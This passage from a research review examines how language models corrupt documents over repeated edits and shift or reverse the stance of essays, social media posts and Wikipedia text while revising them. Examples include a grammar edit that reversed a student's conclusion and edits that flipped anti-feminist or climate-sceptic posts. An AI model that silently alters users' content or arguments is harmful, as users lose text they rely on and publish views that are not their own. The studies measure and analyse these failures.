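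A document's score can fall by 10 points without a tenth of its content vanishing, though VentureBeat describes the fall that way. If a model merges a ledger and puts the wrong sign on every refund, all the entries are still there. One such misunderstanding can affect dozens of entries, which may partly explain why large failures dominate. The researchers did not count how many separate mistakes caused each large failure.

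For a user, the timing of the damage matters as much as its size. A user who checks the document only after the twentieth edit will find the damage but not the edit that caused it, and all the later edits will have built on the damaged version. Checking after each edit takes more work, but it catches a large failure while the last good version is still available.

### Deleted and corrupted content

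A document can lose points because content has disappeared or because content is present but wrong. The researchers separated the two by counting elements such as ledger entries or recipe ingredients, in the 38 domains where such a count makes sense. If *p* is the number of elements in the reconstruction divided by the number in the original, capped at 1, and *s* is the similarity, then

deletion = 1 − *p*

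corruption = *p* − *s*

Deletion and corruption add up to the whole loss, 1 − *s*. If a ledger of 100 entries comes back with 90 and a similarity *s* of 0.7, deletion accounts for 0.1 of the loss and corruption for 0.2.

Deletion made up 70% to 73% of the losses for GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, two of the weakest models, but only 22% to 27% for Claude 4.6 Opus and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. The better models mostly kept the right number of entries but got some of them wrong.

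If a model drops five entries and invents five others, the total stays the same, so the formula misses the deletions and records only corruption. The researchers also sorted individual failures by type, which does not depend on the count. Deletion made up 35% of failures overall, 28% for Claude 4.6 Opus and 43% for GPT-4o. Even GPT-4o corrupted content more often than it deleted it, so its deletions must have been large to account for most of what it lost.

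Deletion in a ledger corresponds to coverage loss in a report, and a rubric would catch much of it. Corruption is harder to notice. A reader is likely to recheck a ledger that has shrunk from four pages to three, but not one that is still four pages long and contains eleven wrong amounts. As models improve, they make fewer errors, but the ones that remain may be harder for a person to find.

### Document size, distractors and tools

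To test the effect of length, the researchers took one long document from each of five domains: accounting, calendars, playlists, satellite data and spreadsheets. They cut each one down to versions of roughly 1,000 to 10,000 tokens and used the same edits on all of them. GPT-5.4 scored 97.3 on the shortest versions and 90.1 on the longest after one round trip. After ten round trips, the scores were 91.4 and 59.9, widening the gap from about 7 points to more than 31.

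With only five documents at each length, the intermediate results are noisy. For example, the 6,000-token versions scored higher than the 4,000-token versions after one round trip. All five documents were lists, chosen because a program can remove entries without spoiling the rest. Essays can't be cut in the same way, so nobody knows whether length would matter as much for them.

Distractor files had a larger effect after ten round trips than after one. Removing them changed the scores of four GPT models by −0.8 to +3.3 points after one round trip, and raised the scores by 2.8 to 8.4 points after ten. The table below shows these results next to the same models' scores with tools.

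| Model | Standard test | Without distractor files | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.5 | 77.8 | 68.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.1 | 74.5 | 63.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.5 | 67.0 | 52.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.5 | 52.3 | 40.4 |

In the standard test, the model reads every file and writes out the result. In the version with tools, it can open, write and delete files and run Python programs, for up to 25 turns per edit. All four models did worse with tools, by about 6 points on average, even though a short program can sort a ledger without altering any amounts and a model can check its own work before it finishes.

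The tools may lower scores by more than that. In the standard test, the model's input included every distractor file. With tools, the model was given only the file names and opened about a fifth of the distractors, so it should have gained some of the benefit shown in the middle column. GPT-5.4 scored 9.5 points lower with tools than it did without distractors.

According to VentureBeat, Laban's explanation is that the models cannot write a reliable program on the spot for every file format, and when programming fails they read the whole file and write it out again. Laban recommends narrow tools made for one kind of document, such as a function that moves an entry within a ledger.

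The tools in this test did not include search-and-replace, so the result is a poor guide to scoped edits.

### Microsoft's clarification

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, which introduced the DELEGATE-52 benchmark, attracted a good deal of attention. Microsoft responded in May 2026 with *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, which describes the benchmark as a diagnostic tool and a stress test of long work with little human checking. The scores do not measure whether a model completed its tasks or whether users were satisfied. The tools were simpler than those in commercial products, which can reduce the damage through checking steps and specialised software. Microsoft also restates the main result as a loss of roughly 19% to 34% for strong models, which fits the scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro at one end and GPT-5.2 at the other.

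Most of this is fair. The tool test covers one basic setup, which is far too little to support a headline such as "AI agents make documents worse." The reminder about task completion is useful because a poor edit can score well on a round trip if it is easy to reverse.

But several of the simplifications made the test easier in some ways than ordinary office work. The documents were short, the edits repeated, and each instruction was complete and precise. Larger documents and more distractor files made the results worse. The test was severe because nobody looked at the document between edits.

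The claim about commercial products is the weakest part because Microsoft gives no figures for it, but it is plausible for structured documents. For example, after a model splits a ledger, a program can add up the category files and compare the total with the original, and a mismatch indicates an error.

*RevGuard* (2026) describes a working system that checks edits to documents in LaTeX, a typesetting language common in science. The system holds back each edit until a program has compared it with a contract, a set of rules about what may change in that version of the document. In the main experiment, the system let through none of the deliberately introduced faults. Git, an ordinary version-control program, combined changes without reporting a conflict in 176 cases, and the results contained 123 of the faults.

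That supports Microsoft's general point that checks around a model can prevent damage the model would otherwise do, but it does not show that they would prevent most of the losses in DELEGATE-52. The *RevGuard* experiments used small, local edits, where a rule can protect everything outside one passage. Splitting a ledger by category moves every entry, so such a rule has nothing to protect. The checks also did not establish whether the edited text was factually correct.

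### From ledgers to prose

The researchers consider a model ready for unsupervised work if it scores 98 or more. Python was the only domain in which most models reached that score, and Microsoft puts the average loss there at under 1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached it in 11 of the 52 domains. Models did badly on fiction, recipes and earnings statements. The researchers suggest that training favours code and other formal material because a program can check the answers.

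In single round trips, GPT-5.2 averaged 97.3 on science and engineering documents, 95.6 on code and configuration files, and 89.9 on everyday documents. It did worse on texts with many function words, such as "the" and "of", which are common in prose, and better on texts that repeat the same phrases. Both effects were small, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and they don't explain the whole pattern. Creative and media documents had the highest share of function words but still scored 94.4, ahead of structured records at 91.5. Prose seems to be harder for models to preserve than code, but knowing whether a document is prose helps only a little in predicting how well a model will preserve it.

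The documents in DELEGATE-52 are closer to those in ordinary revision than the edits are. Every edit had to be paired with another that exactly reversed it. This ruled out edits that only add material, and requests to improve the style, since no single instruction would restore the old wording. In the invented council brief, the requests for a timetable and for a more concrete paragraph would both have been excluded. The models reorganised and converted documents without trying to improve them, and no user returned with comments on the last draft.

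The scores would also reveal little stance drift, because none of the scoring methods compares how strongly two versions of a text assert the same claim. A parser that reads a recipe as a list of ingredients and steps ignores the difference between "may" and "will". The fiction domain has its own method, designed for creative writing, but it doesn't make that comparison either. The benchmark can detect missing or changed content, but an argument could keep all its content and become less cautious without lowering the model's score.

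The finding about large failures is most likely to matter for prose because it concerns how damage is spread over time. MR DRE reported its break rate as an average over many reports. An average of 30% could mean that every report lost some content or that a few lost nearly everything, and the published averages are not enough to determine which. If reports fail the way ledgers do, a user cannot infer much about the fourth revision from three that went well.

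The size of the losses is less likely to carry over. Many of the edits in DELEGATE-52 touch most of the document, so the model has to reproduce nearly all of it correctly in a new arrangement. Changing one paragraph requires far less, provided the model leaves the others alone. Consistent with this, GPT-5.2 scored lower on edits that involved splitting, merging or classifying content than on those that involved manipulating short strings of text. But the correlations were all below 0.1, so the kind of edit explained very little of the variation. The number of operations made a clearer difference, with single-operation edits averaging 94.0 and five-operation edits averaging 82.6.

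## Argumentative essays edited by people and by models

Round trips like those in DELEGATE-52 cannot test a request such as "improve this essay", so an experiment on argumentative writing needs another standard for how much a revision should change. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used human revision as the standard in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*. They had language models revise the first drafts of essays that students had already revised by hand, then compared the models' revisions with the students'.

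The essays come from ArgRewrite-v2, a public collection of drafts by 86 university students. In 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, each student wrote an opinion piece for a local newspaper, for or against self-driving cars. An expert commented on everything from word choice to the quality of the evidence, and the student wrote a second draft in response. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts and the comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. Each essay therefore has one second draft that its author wrote without a model's help and several that models wrote from the same first draft and comments.

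The models revised every essay under five instructions: general revision, minimal edits, grammar, completion and expansion. The researchers describe minimal edits as making only necessary corrections, but the prompt they print includes the instruction to "rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count". Completion and expansion require new material, so a large change under either isn't a failure. General revision and grammar are therefore the fairest comparisons with the students.

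### Two measures of change

An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers and is trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. With these numbers as coordinates, each draft is a point and each revision is an arrow from the first draft to the second. Abdulhai and colleagues reduced the coordinates to two with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the points vary most. A longer arrow indicates a larger change to the essay. If the arrows for many different essays point in the same direction, the revisions are changing those essays in a similar way.

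The arrows for the students' edits were short and pointed in many directions, while those for the models' edits were longer, nearly parallel, and ended in a region with no human drafts. GPT-5-mini moved the essays furthest under general revision and Claude Haiku moved them least.

The second measure, Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), compares how often each word occurs. If *p*(*w*) and *q*(*w*) are the shares of the first and second drafts that consist of the word *w*, and *m*(*w*) is the average of the two shares, then

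JSD = ½ Σ *p*(*w*) log(*p*(*w*) ÷ *m*(*w*)) + ½ Σ *q*(*w*) log(*q*(*w*) ÷ *m*(*w*))

The result is 0 when both drafts use the same words in the same proportions, and is highest when they share no words. Most student revisions scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Under general revision with the expert's comments, Claude Haiku averaged 0.476. GPT-5-mini scored nearly three times as high as the students, with many essays above 0.7.

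Under the "minimal" instruction, the averages were 0.570 for Claude Haiku, 0.576 for Gemini and 0.616 for GPT-5-mini. Claude Haiku replaced more of the vocabulary under this instruction than when it was simply told to revise. This is unsurprising, since the "minimal" prompt asked for a rewrite. The study therefore provides little evidence about how models behave when a user asks for minimal edits.

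Neither measure isolates stance. "Self-driving cars are safe, not dangerous" and "Self-driving cars are dangerous, not safe" contain the same words, so the divergence between them is zero. Replacing "cars" with "vehicles" throughout an essay raises the divergence without changing the argument. Embeddings respond to both meaning and style, and the models changed the style a great deal. Under general revision, they cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and used 57% to 90% more adjectives, while the students typically changed each part of speech by less than 5%. Some of the parallel movement must come from this shift to formal prose, and the study does not separate it from any change in the argument. A stance preservation rate would be a more direct test because it measures whether the stated position survives.

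Human revision is also an imperfect baseline. The students were revising their own work, and people are often reluctant to cut sentences they have just written. The students' small edits may therefore change less than a good revision requires. Authors can also legitimately change their minds between drafts.

Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *CLEAR*, had other models improve the same essays. In an average first draft, Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B merged sentences 5.5 times and carried over fewer than two sentences one for one. It seldom added or deleted a whole sentence. Merging is a likely source of stance changes because it requires choosing how two claims relate and which qualifiers to keep.

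The two studies' findings on tone differ. Huber and Niklaus found that models made English texts more negative. Abdulhai and colleagues found 37% to 54% more positive words and 24% to 38% more negative ones under general revision. One study scored overall sentiment and the other counted words from a list, and they used different models and prompts. Even so, the common direction in the embedding plots may not hold for every model.

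### A conclusion that changed under a grammar edit

The most serious claim, which Abdulhai and colleagues make on their project page, is that models shift an essay's meaning more than human editors do, even when asked only to edit its grammar. The shifts reported in the paper's appendix make this look less alarming. Measured with one embedding model, grammar edits by Gemini and GPT-5-mini moved the essays by 0.04 to 0.05, compared with 0.20 to 0.38 for the minimal and expansion instructions.

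Much of the shift also seems to depend on the expert's comments. Measured with a second embedding model, the shift from grammar edits was 0.033 for Gemini and 0.042 for GPT-5-mini when the input included the comments, but 0.012 and 0.013 without them. The instruction to "revise this essay for grammar" mostly worked without the comments, but the comments often asked for better claims and evidence, which conflicted with that instruction.

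However, a small average can hide a bad edit, as one example in the paper shows. A student had concluded that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready" for them. Claude Haiku's grammar edit says "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the student's reason. The edit also makes the verdict more certain by removing "perhaps", and adds the condition that America is not ready until it can introduce the cars efficiently. It inserts a new claim about production costs in the preceding sentence.

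None of these changes corrects a grammatical error. The expert's comments could conceivably explain the remark about production costs, but it is hard to see how they could explain the reversal. The new passage doesn't make sense, since it says that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits and gives this as the reason America is not ready. A judge that sorted essays into "for" and "against" could easily miss the problem, because both versions say the country is not ready.

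In another example, GPT-5-mini made a general revision of a student's essay that listed four objections to self-driving cars before supporting them. The revision still supported the cars but reduced the objections to a remark that the technology is imperfect and needs development and regulation. It also took a stronger stance by calling continued investment and deployment "the responsible course", which the student's paragraph had not done.

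Abdulhai and colleagues selected these examples to illustrate the problem. They do not count how many of the 86 essays had a different conclusion after revision under each instruction, so the claim that the models shift essays towards supporting self-driving cars rests on a few cases. They could have counted these, since they used an LLM judge to label the stance of essays in their other experiment.

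### Writing with a model available

For that experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues recruited 100 native English speakers in the United States to write essays on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 people to write without a model and 55 to write with access to GPT-4o-mini in a chat window. The second group could use the model as much or as little as they liked.

Before analysing the essays, the researchers divided the 55 people in the second group by how they had used the model. They classed 28 as light users, whose transcripts were consistent with their reports that the model had generated less than 40% of their text. Twelve of these light users had not let it generate any of the essay. The other 27 people in the group were heavy users. GPT-4o then judged whether each essay argued for the proposition, argued against it or stayed neutral.

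The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than in the control group (p = 0.017). This is a relative increase, so if 40% of the control essays had been neutral, about 68% of the heavy users' essays would have been. Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as the control group was with theirs.

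The researchers randomised access to the model, but the participants chose how heavily to use it. People with no strong opinion about money and happiness, or little interest in the task, may have been more likely to let the model write the essay, and they might have written a neutral one anyway. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who did not would preserve the randomisation. If the light users wrote neutral essays as often as the control group, the increase across all 55 would be about 34%, which would be much harder to distinguish from chance in a study of this size.

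The experiment also has no record of what the participants thought beforehand. The opening questionnaire asked about writing habits and attitudes to AI, but not about money or happiness. Abdulhai and colleagues infer that the heavy users' essays fail to convey the users' actual opinions. The low ratings for voice are consistent with this, but an essay can sound unlike its author and still take the author's position. Heavy users who had the model write the essay from scratch also had no earlier draft from which the stance could have drifted.

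The light users showed no comparable shift. Their essays were scattered among the control group's in the embedding plot, and both groups rated their work about the same. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that using a model for information or advice avoids the distortion. That is plausible, though people with a settled view may also have had less reason to have the model write for them.

Some light users did take wording from the model. One pasted in a draft and asked how to make it clearer, then later asked whether a revised version was "good to go". The first draft said that money "is not needed for happiness", while the final essay says it is "not strictly necessary". It is unclear from the published transcript whether the model or the participant introduced the hedge. The position softened slightly over two rounds of advice on clarity, though the participant never asked for a change of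 view in either request.

### Social media posts on contested issues

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) at the University of Oxford and the Hasso Plattner Institute measured the stance of model edits directly and on a much larger scale. They started with human-written texts already labelled as for or against one of 13 contested topics. Models edited existing Twitter posts and wrote new posts from single-sentence arguments. The system instruction was to make posts clear and concise "while keeping the user's voice and meaning", and the user requests were to improve a post, polish it or make it more engaging.

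To score stance, the researchers used five embedding models. Each compares a text with the average embedding of known "for" texts and the average of known "against" texts. A weighted average of the five results gives a score from 0 (against) to 1 (for). If a post scores *x* before the edit and *y* after it, the bias of the edit is

*β* = *y* − *x*

The main analysis covers four open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) and excludes edits that crossed 0.5, because a user would probably not publish a post that contradicted their own view. Even in the remaining edits, Gemma 3 12B shifted the Twitter posts on all six topics, towards "for" on abortion, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and towards "against" on atheism. Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B behaved similarly. Qwen3 8B was largely neutral, with a moderate shift only on feminism.

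One feminist wrote that wanting a better world for everyone "makes me ugly". In Llama's version, being an advocate for equality "makes me unapologetically beautiful", and the score rises from 0.70 to 0.97. The post is still feminist, but the irony is gone and the author sounds far more enthusiastic.

The excluded edits make the models look worse. The table gives the percentage of edits that reversed a post's stance on four of the Twitter topics. In each cell, the first figure is for posts that went from "against" to "for" and the second is for the reverse. GPT-5.6 Luna is one of five additional models the researchers tested.

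| Model | Feminism | Climate change | Atheism | Donald Trump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 60.8 / 0.4 | 56.7 / 6.4 | 1.3 / 19.3 | 7.7 / 7.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.7 / 1.2 | 47.3 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 17.3 | 8.8 / 10.3 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 59.4 / 1.2 | 50.1 / 3.5 | 3.6 / 19.3 | 12.4 / 9.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 30.0 / 1.3 | 21.5 / 3.3 | 1.9 / 4.9 | 5.0 / 4.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 18.8 / 0.9 | 14.9 / 0.6 | 3.6 / 1.5 | 3.6 / 2.7 |

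Qwen3 8B therefore looks neutral partly because the main analysis leaves out its largest changes. It reversed the stance of 30% of anti-feminist posts, compared with 1.3% of feminist ones. GPT-5.6 Luna reversed a smaller share of posts on these topics, but its errors on feminism and climate change were just as one-sided. Larger models from the same family were not reliably better. On feminism, the larger versions of Gemma and Llama reversed fewer "against" posts than the smaller ones, while the larger Qwen reversed more.

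Some of these reversals are probably scoring errors, since the classifiers put only about 87% of the original Twitter posts on the correct side. But random errors should occur in both directions, as they seem to for Donald Trump, so they cannot explain a ratio of 60.8 to 0.4.

Angry posts may be more common on one side of an issue than the other, and models tend to make posts polite. A classifier that associates politeness with support for feminism would then systematically record a change of stance when only the tone had changed. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested whether their scores respond to stance. When they told Gemma to support conservative or liberal views, its bias moved in the expected direction. This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a constant error caused by tone. Human raters could have settled the question, and the researchers acknowledge that the study would benefit from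 them.

The printed examples show that at least some reversals are real. One post expressed sarcastic alarm at ice cracking in summer and ended with a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. Ministral removed the sarcasm and reversed the stance, writing that "new research shows Arctic ice thinning even in summer" and ending with a hashtag for climate action. The original never mentioned any research. In another case, Llama replaced a hashtag calling abortion murder with "ProChoice".

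Short posts are an especially hard test because a sarcastic sentence gives the model little context, whereas a policy brief usually states its position several times. Complete reversals are so probably much rarer in long documents. A user would probably notice a reversed hashtag, but would be less likely to notice that a post had become somewhat more enthusiastic.

A model's stated opinion does not reliably predict the direction of its edits. Tsirtsis and colleagues found a moderate correlation between models' stated opinions and the bias of their edits, but atheism was an exception. The models wrote favourably about atheism when asked for a statement, but tended to push other people's posts against it.

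### Corrections to biased Wikipedia text

In the experiments so far, the user did not ask for a change of stance. Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Like an AI*, studied a task in which some change is the point: rewriting sentences that Wikipedia editors had flagged for violating its rule on neutrality. They had GPT-4, in a version from early 2024, rewrite 200 flagged passages in four ways and compared the results with what the editors had done. Two measures describe the overlap:

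precision = words removed by both ÷ words removed by the model

recall = words removed by both ÷ words removed by the editor

The model removed most of the words the editors had removed (average recall 0.79), but most of the words it removed were ones the editors had kept (average precision 0.37). It changed about 14 words per passage, compared with fewer than 4 for the editors. The editors mainly deleted words, while the model added more than it removed. In one case, an editor deleted only the word "unfortunately", and the model made that change along with many others.

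Telling the model to edit only what was necessary helped somewhat. With the simpler of the two prompting methods, it raised precision from 0.37 to 0.47 but lowered recall from 0.77 to 0.67, so the model missed more of the biased words.

Some of the extra changes that lower precision may not be mistakes, because precision is measured against a single editor's solution. One passage said that a herbal medicine clinic "can treat" various conditions. The Wikipedia editor changed this to "treats", which is an even stronger claim. GPT-4 wrote "claims to treat" in one version and "provides services" in another, and both are more neutral than the editor's correction.

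Readers may not object to the additional changes. When 147 crowdworkers compared the two kinds of rewrite without knowing who had written them, they chose the model's as more neutral about 70% of the time. They also found the model's versions more fluent. The heavy users in the essay experiment were also satisfied with writing that did not sound like their own. So people's approval of a revised text is weak evidence that the revision kept to what they asked for.

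### From one edit to many

The revision experiments with essays, posts and Wikipedia passages all measure a single round. They are evidence that models push text in a particular direction when they edit it, but any claim that the push accumulates over many rounds is an inference.

A formula from Tsirtsis and colleagues shows what the inference assumes. They use it to model how edited posts spread opinions through a social network, but it can also describe successive drafts. Suppose that an edit moves a text's stance score part of the way towards a fixed point *ν*, and that a share *m* of the distance remains afterwards. After *n* rounds, a text that started at *x₀* has the score

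*xₙ* = *ν* + *mⁿ*(*x₀* − *ν*)

If a text starts slightly against a proposal, with a score of 0.4, and a model closes 20% of the remaining distance to 0.8 in each round, the score is 0.48 after one round, a change that a reader might not notice. The score passes the midpoint in the second round and reaches 0.67 after five rounds and 0.76 after ten.

The calculation assumes that the model shifts its own prose as strongly as it shifts a person's, which may be wrong. If much of the measured shift comes from converting informal writing into the model's usual style, the first edit will do most of the converting and leave little for later edits to change. The drift would then stop well short of what the formula predicts. Testing this requires an experiment in which the model repeatedly edits its own drafts.

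## Measuring whether a stated position survives

Word counts and embeddings are only indirect evidence of whether a text's position has changed. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Stance Drift*. They gave a model a position, had it write an argument for it, and checked whether the same model could work out the position from the argument alone.

The 112 propositions come from a public collection of debate topics, such as "We should subsidize vocational education". The five positions are agree strongly, agree, neutral, disagree and disagree strongly. In the writing step, the model receives a proposition and a position and writes an argument of at most 100 words that expresses the position without naming it. In the reading step, it receives the proposition and the argument, with no record of the writing step, and picks one of the five positions. The researchers ran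 100 trials for each position on each proposition, or about 56,000 arguments per model.

Liu and colleagues use "stance drift" to mean any mismatch between the assigned position and the label. This definition is broader than a change between two drafts. The test involves only one text, and a mismatch can arise because the model argued for the wrong position or because it misread a good argument.

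### The transition matrix

The results for a proposition form a five-by-five table called a transition matrix. The entry *Pᵢⱼ* is the probability that an argument written from position *i* receives label *j*, so each row adds up to 1. A perfect model would have 1s on the diagonal and 0s everywhere else. The stance preservation rate is the average of the diagonal:

stance preservation rate = (*P₁₁* + *P₂₂* + *P₃₃* + *P₄₄* + *P₅₅*) ÷ 5

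Picking labels at random would give 0.2. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, averaged over all the propositions, the rate is

(0.996 + 0.147 + 0.703 + 0.136 + 0.982) ÷ 5 = 0.593

Liu and colleagues sort the mismatches into five patterns. Polarization turns a mild position into a strong one on the same side, and moderation does the reverse. Moderation to neutral turns any position for or against into a neutral one. Flipping moves a position to the opposite side. Deviation from neutrality turns a neutral position into one for or against. The table shows, in per cent, where GPT-5.4's arguments ended up.

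| Assigned position | Unchanged | Polarization | Moderation | Moderation to neutral | Flipping | Deviation from neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 99.6 | – | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | – |
| Agree | 14.7 | 77.7 | – | 0.0 | 7.6 | – |
| Neutral | 70.3 | – | – | – | – | 29.7 |
| Disagree | 13.6 | 86.3 | – | 0.0 | 0.1 | – |
| Disagree strongly | 98.2 | – | 0.8 | 0.0 | 1.1 | – |
| Average | 59.3 | 32.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 5.9 |

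Strong positions almost always survived, but most mild ones ended up labeled strong. A model that never used the two mild labels but made no other mistakes would score 60%. GPT-5.4 scored 59.3%, so it was effectively using something close to a three-point scale.

None of the nine models reached 0.7 with the default prompts. GPT-4.1 did best at 0.686, followed by Llama-3.3-70B at 0.683, and GPT-3.5-turbo did worst at 0.438. GPT-5.4 came fourth. Polarization was the largest pattern for seven models, and flipping was the largest for GPT-3.5-turbo and the small Gemma model.

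Some models preserved a mild position better than a strong one on the same side. Llama-4-Maverick recovered "disagree" 64% of the time but "disagree strongly" 52% of the time, and it put 34% of the strongly opposed arguments on the supporting side. Llama-3.1-8B recovered "agree" twice as often as "agree strongly".

### Attempts to fix the drift with prompts

Liu and colleagues tried most of their remedies on GPT-4o-mini, which scored 0.570 by default. Always taking the most probable label gave 0.571, reversing the options gave 0.584, and averaging five readings with the options shuffled each time gave 0.569. Randomness and option order therefore explain very little of the drift.

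Adding three worked examples to each prompt gave 0.573. The examples covered "agree strongly", "neutral" and "disagree strongly", so the model saw no example of a mild argument, the kind it handled worst. Its success rate fell from 31% to 20% for "disagree" and rose from 78% to 91% for "disagree strongly". Examples of mild arguments might have worked better, but the researchers did not try them.

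The remedy called assertion has the model choose a position in words before converting it to a letter. The result is 0.589 in the paper's main text, but the success rates in its appendix average 0.559, slightly below the default. Assertion improved results on neutral arguments but made them much worse on opposing ones. The share of "disagree" arguments that the model placed on the supporting side rose from 4.5% to 32%.

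Reflection adds an instruction to compare the argument with the assigned position, or the label with the argument, and to revise if they do not match. It raised GPT-4o-mini's rate to only 0.586. The researchers also tried it on GPT-5.4, first unchanged, then phrased from the viewpoint of an impartial reviewer, and finally with that wording and medium reasoning effort, which lets the model reason for longer before answering. The next table gives the results in per cent.

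| GPT-5.4 configuration | Preservation rate | Success for "agree" | Success for "neutral" | Success for "disagree" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 59.3 | 14.7 | 70.3 | 13.6 |
| Reflection | 61.3 | 23.5 | 69.9 | 15.6 |
| Third-person reflection | 63.7 | 29.8 | 72.1 | 24.4 |
| Third-person reflection with medium reasoning | 77.5 | 72.2 | 60.7 | 66.6 |

Reflection without the extra reasoning turned fewer "agree" arguments into "agree strongly", but it raised the share that flipped from 7.6% to 25.2%. Adding the reasoning cut that share to 1% and produced by far the largest gain, though errors on neutral arguments increased.

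The researchers did not test reasoning without reflection, so the reflection prompt may have contributed little to the final score. They also turned reasoning on in both steps, so the model may have written better mild arguments or only become better at recognising them.

### Who misplaced the position, the writer or the reader?

To separate writing errors from reading errors, Liu and colleagues had nine people label the position taken in 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments on the proposition "The use of AI should be abandoned", with 20 arguments for each position. The annotators did not know which position the model had been assigned. The researchers used the annotators' most common label for each argument as the reference. They counted a writing error if the reference differed from the assigned position, and a reading error if it differed from GPT-5.4's most common label over nine readings. An argument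 could have both errors.

| Assigned position | Writing errors (out of 20) | Reading errors (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 0 | 0 |
| Agree | 20 | 19 |
| Neutral | 5 | 13 |
| Disagree | 0 | 20 |
| Disagree strongly | 1 | 1 |

Human readers found all 20 "disagree" arguments mildly opposed to the proposition, but GPT-5.4 labelled every one "disagree strongly". The arguments therefore had the right strength, and the polarization of "disagree" on this proposition came entirely from GPT-5.4 misreading them.

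The "agree" arguments failed for a different reason. All 20 argued against abandoning AI, including one that began "AI should not be abandoned, but its use should be approached carefully." The proposition is probably part of the problem, because it is so extreme that even a moderate opinion of AI amounts to rejecting it. A model that moderates its argument can easily end up on the wrong side.

The same difficulty affects the neutral arguments. One compared the benefits of AI with its harms and included the claim that abandoning it entirely "may be premature". The people labeled this argument neutral, and GPT-5.4 labeled it "disagree". Both labels are defensible, since someone who thinks it is premature to abandon AI disagrees with abandoning it, at least for now.

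These counts are a poor guide to the other propositions. GPT-5.4 flipped all 20 "agree" arguments here, but an average of 7.6% over the full set. The researchers present the study as a proof of concept and explain that each annotator took about four hours to read 100 arguments.

Individual annotators matched the majority label 74% of the time, against 47% for GPT-5.4. The comparison somewhat favours the annotators, because their own votes count towards the majority and the model's does not, but only a very large correction would close the 27-point gap. Annotators also disagreed with the majority about one time in four, so the right label was often debatable.

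### "Agree" and "agree strongly"

Neither prompt explains how "agree" differs from "agree strongly". A reader could reserve the strong label for forceful language, or use it for any argument that concedes nothing to the other side. One "disagree" argument in the human study was that giving up AI would throw away major benefits, and that strict rules should be adopted instead. This is a firm rejection of the proposition but also a cautious view of AI, so two careful readers could easily label it differently.

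People generally find such distinctions hard. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), pairs of human annotators rating the stance of model-written text chose the same level 54.5% of the time and came within one point of each other 90.6% of the time. The middle of a scale tends to be hardest to rate. *When Reviews Disagree* (2026) graded how strongly peer reviews contradict each other and reported an agreement score of 0.47 for mild contradictions and 0.72 for strong ones, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

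Clear definitions can help annotators agree on a text's stance. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) defined the levels by what a text contains. A text is "only pro" if it presents only the good side of an issue, and "mostly pro" if it also briefly mentions the bad side. Two annotators disagreed on 14 of 500 texts, but the best of 13 language models reached an F1 of only 0.77 against their labels. Its F1 rose to 0.88 when the "only" and "mostly" levels were merged, so much of its error came from confusing those two levels.

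Liu and colleagues argue against attributing the drift to reading difficulty. If readers found strength hard to judge, they would label strong arguments as mild about as often as the reverse, yet polarization exceeded moderation in all nine models. This rules out a symmetric error but not a reader preference for the strong labels, which would produce the same imbalance. The human study found such a preference for "disagree".

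A similar test suggests that the tendency extends beyond political arguments. Vera Pichardo (2026), in *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 write 345 survey answers, each aimed at a rating from 1 to 5, on subjects such as satisfaction and trust, and then rate them. Its ratings matched the intended ones 73% of the time and were never off by more than one point. The average error was close to zero at the ends of the scale. Answers aimed at a 2 were rated 0.66 points too low on average, so at least about two thirds of them received a 1.

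When GPT-4o rated the same answers, it recovered 75%, hardly more than Claude. Liu and colleagues used one model for both steps in every run, and this small difference suggests that using a different model as the reader might not have changed their results much. However, survey answers are a much easier case than arguments about public policy.

Models that read for stance can also err towards neutral. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) had three open-weight models label tweets about abortion as "for", "against" or "neither". Human labellers had marked 67.5% of the tweets "against", but with a neutral prompt the models marked only 28% to 44% that way, because they labelled too many "neither". In *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026), changing only the scale's format, range or sign moved about 20% of texts into another category. A preservation rate therefore depends on the scale and the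 reader as well as the writer.

### For, neutral or against

Merging "agree strongly" with "agree", and "disagree strongly" with "disagree", removes the uncertainty about strength. The published figures allow this calculation because polarization and moderation change only the strength of a position. Only moderation to neutral, flipping and deviation from neutrality still count as drift. For GPT-5.4 they add up to 0.000 + 0.018 + 0.059 = 0.077, so about 92% of its arguments kept their side or stayed neutral.

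| Model | Same label on the five-point scale (%) | Same side or still neutral (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 69 | 95 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 68 | 89 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 67 | 85 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59 | 92 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57 | 84 |
| Qwen3-A3B | 55 | 83 |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 52 | 72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51 | 77 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 44 | 68 |

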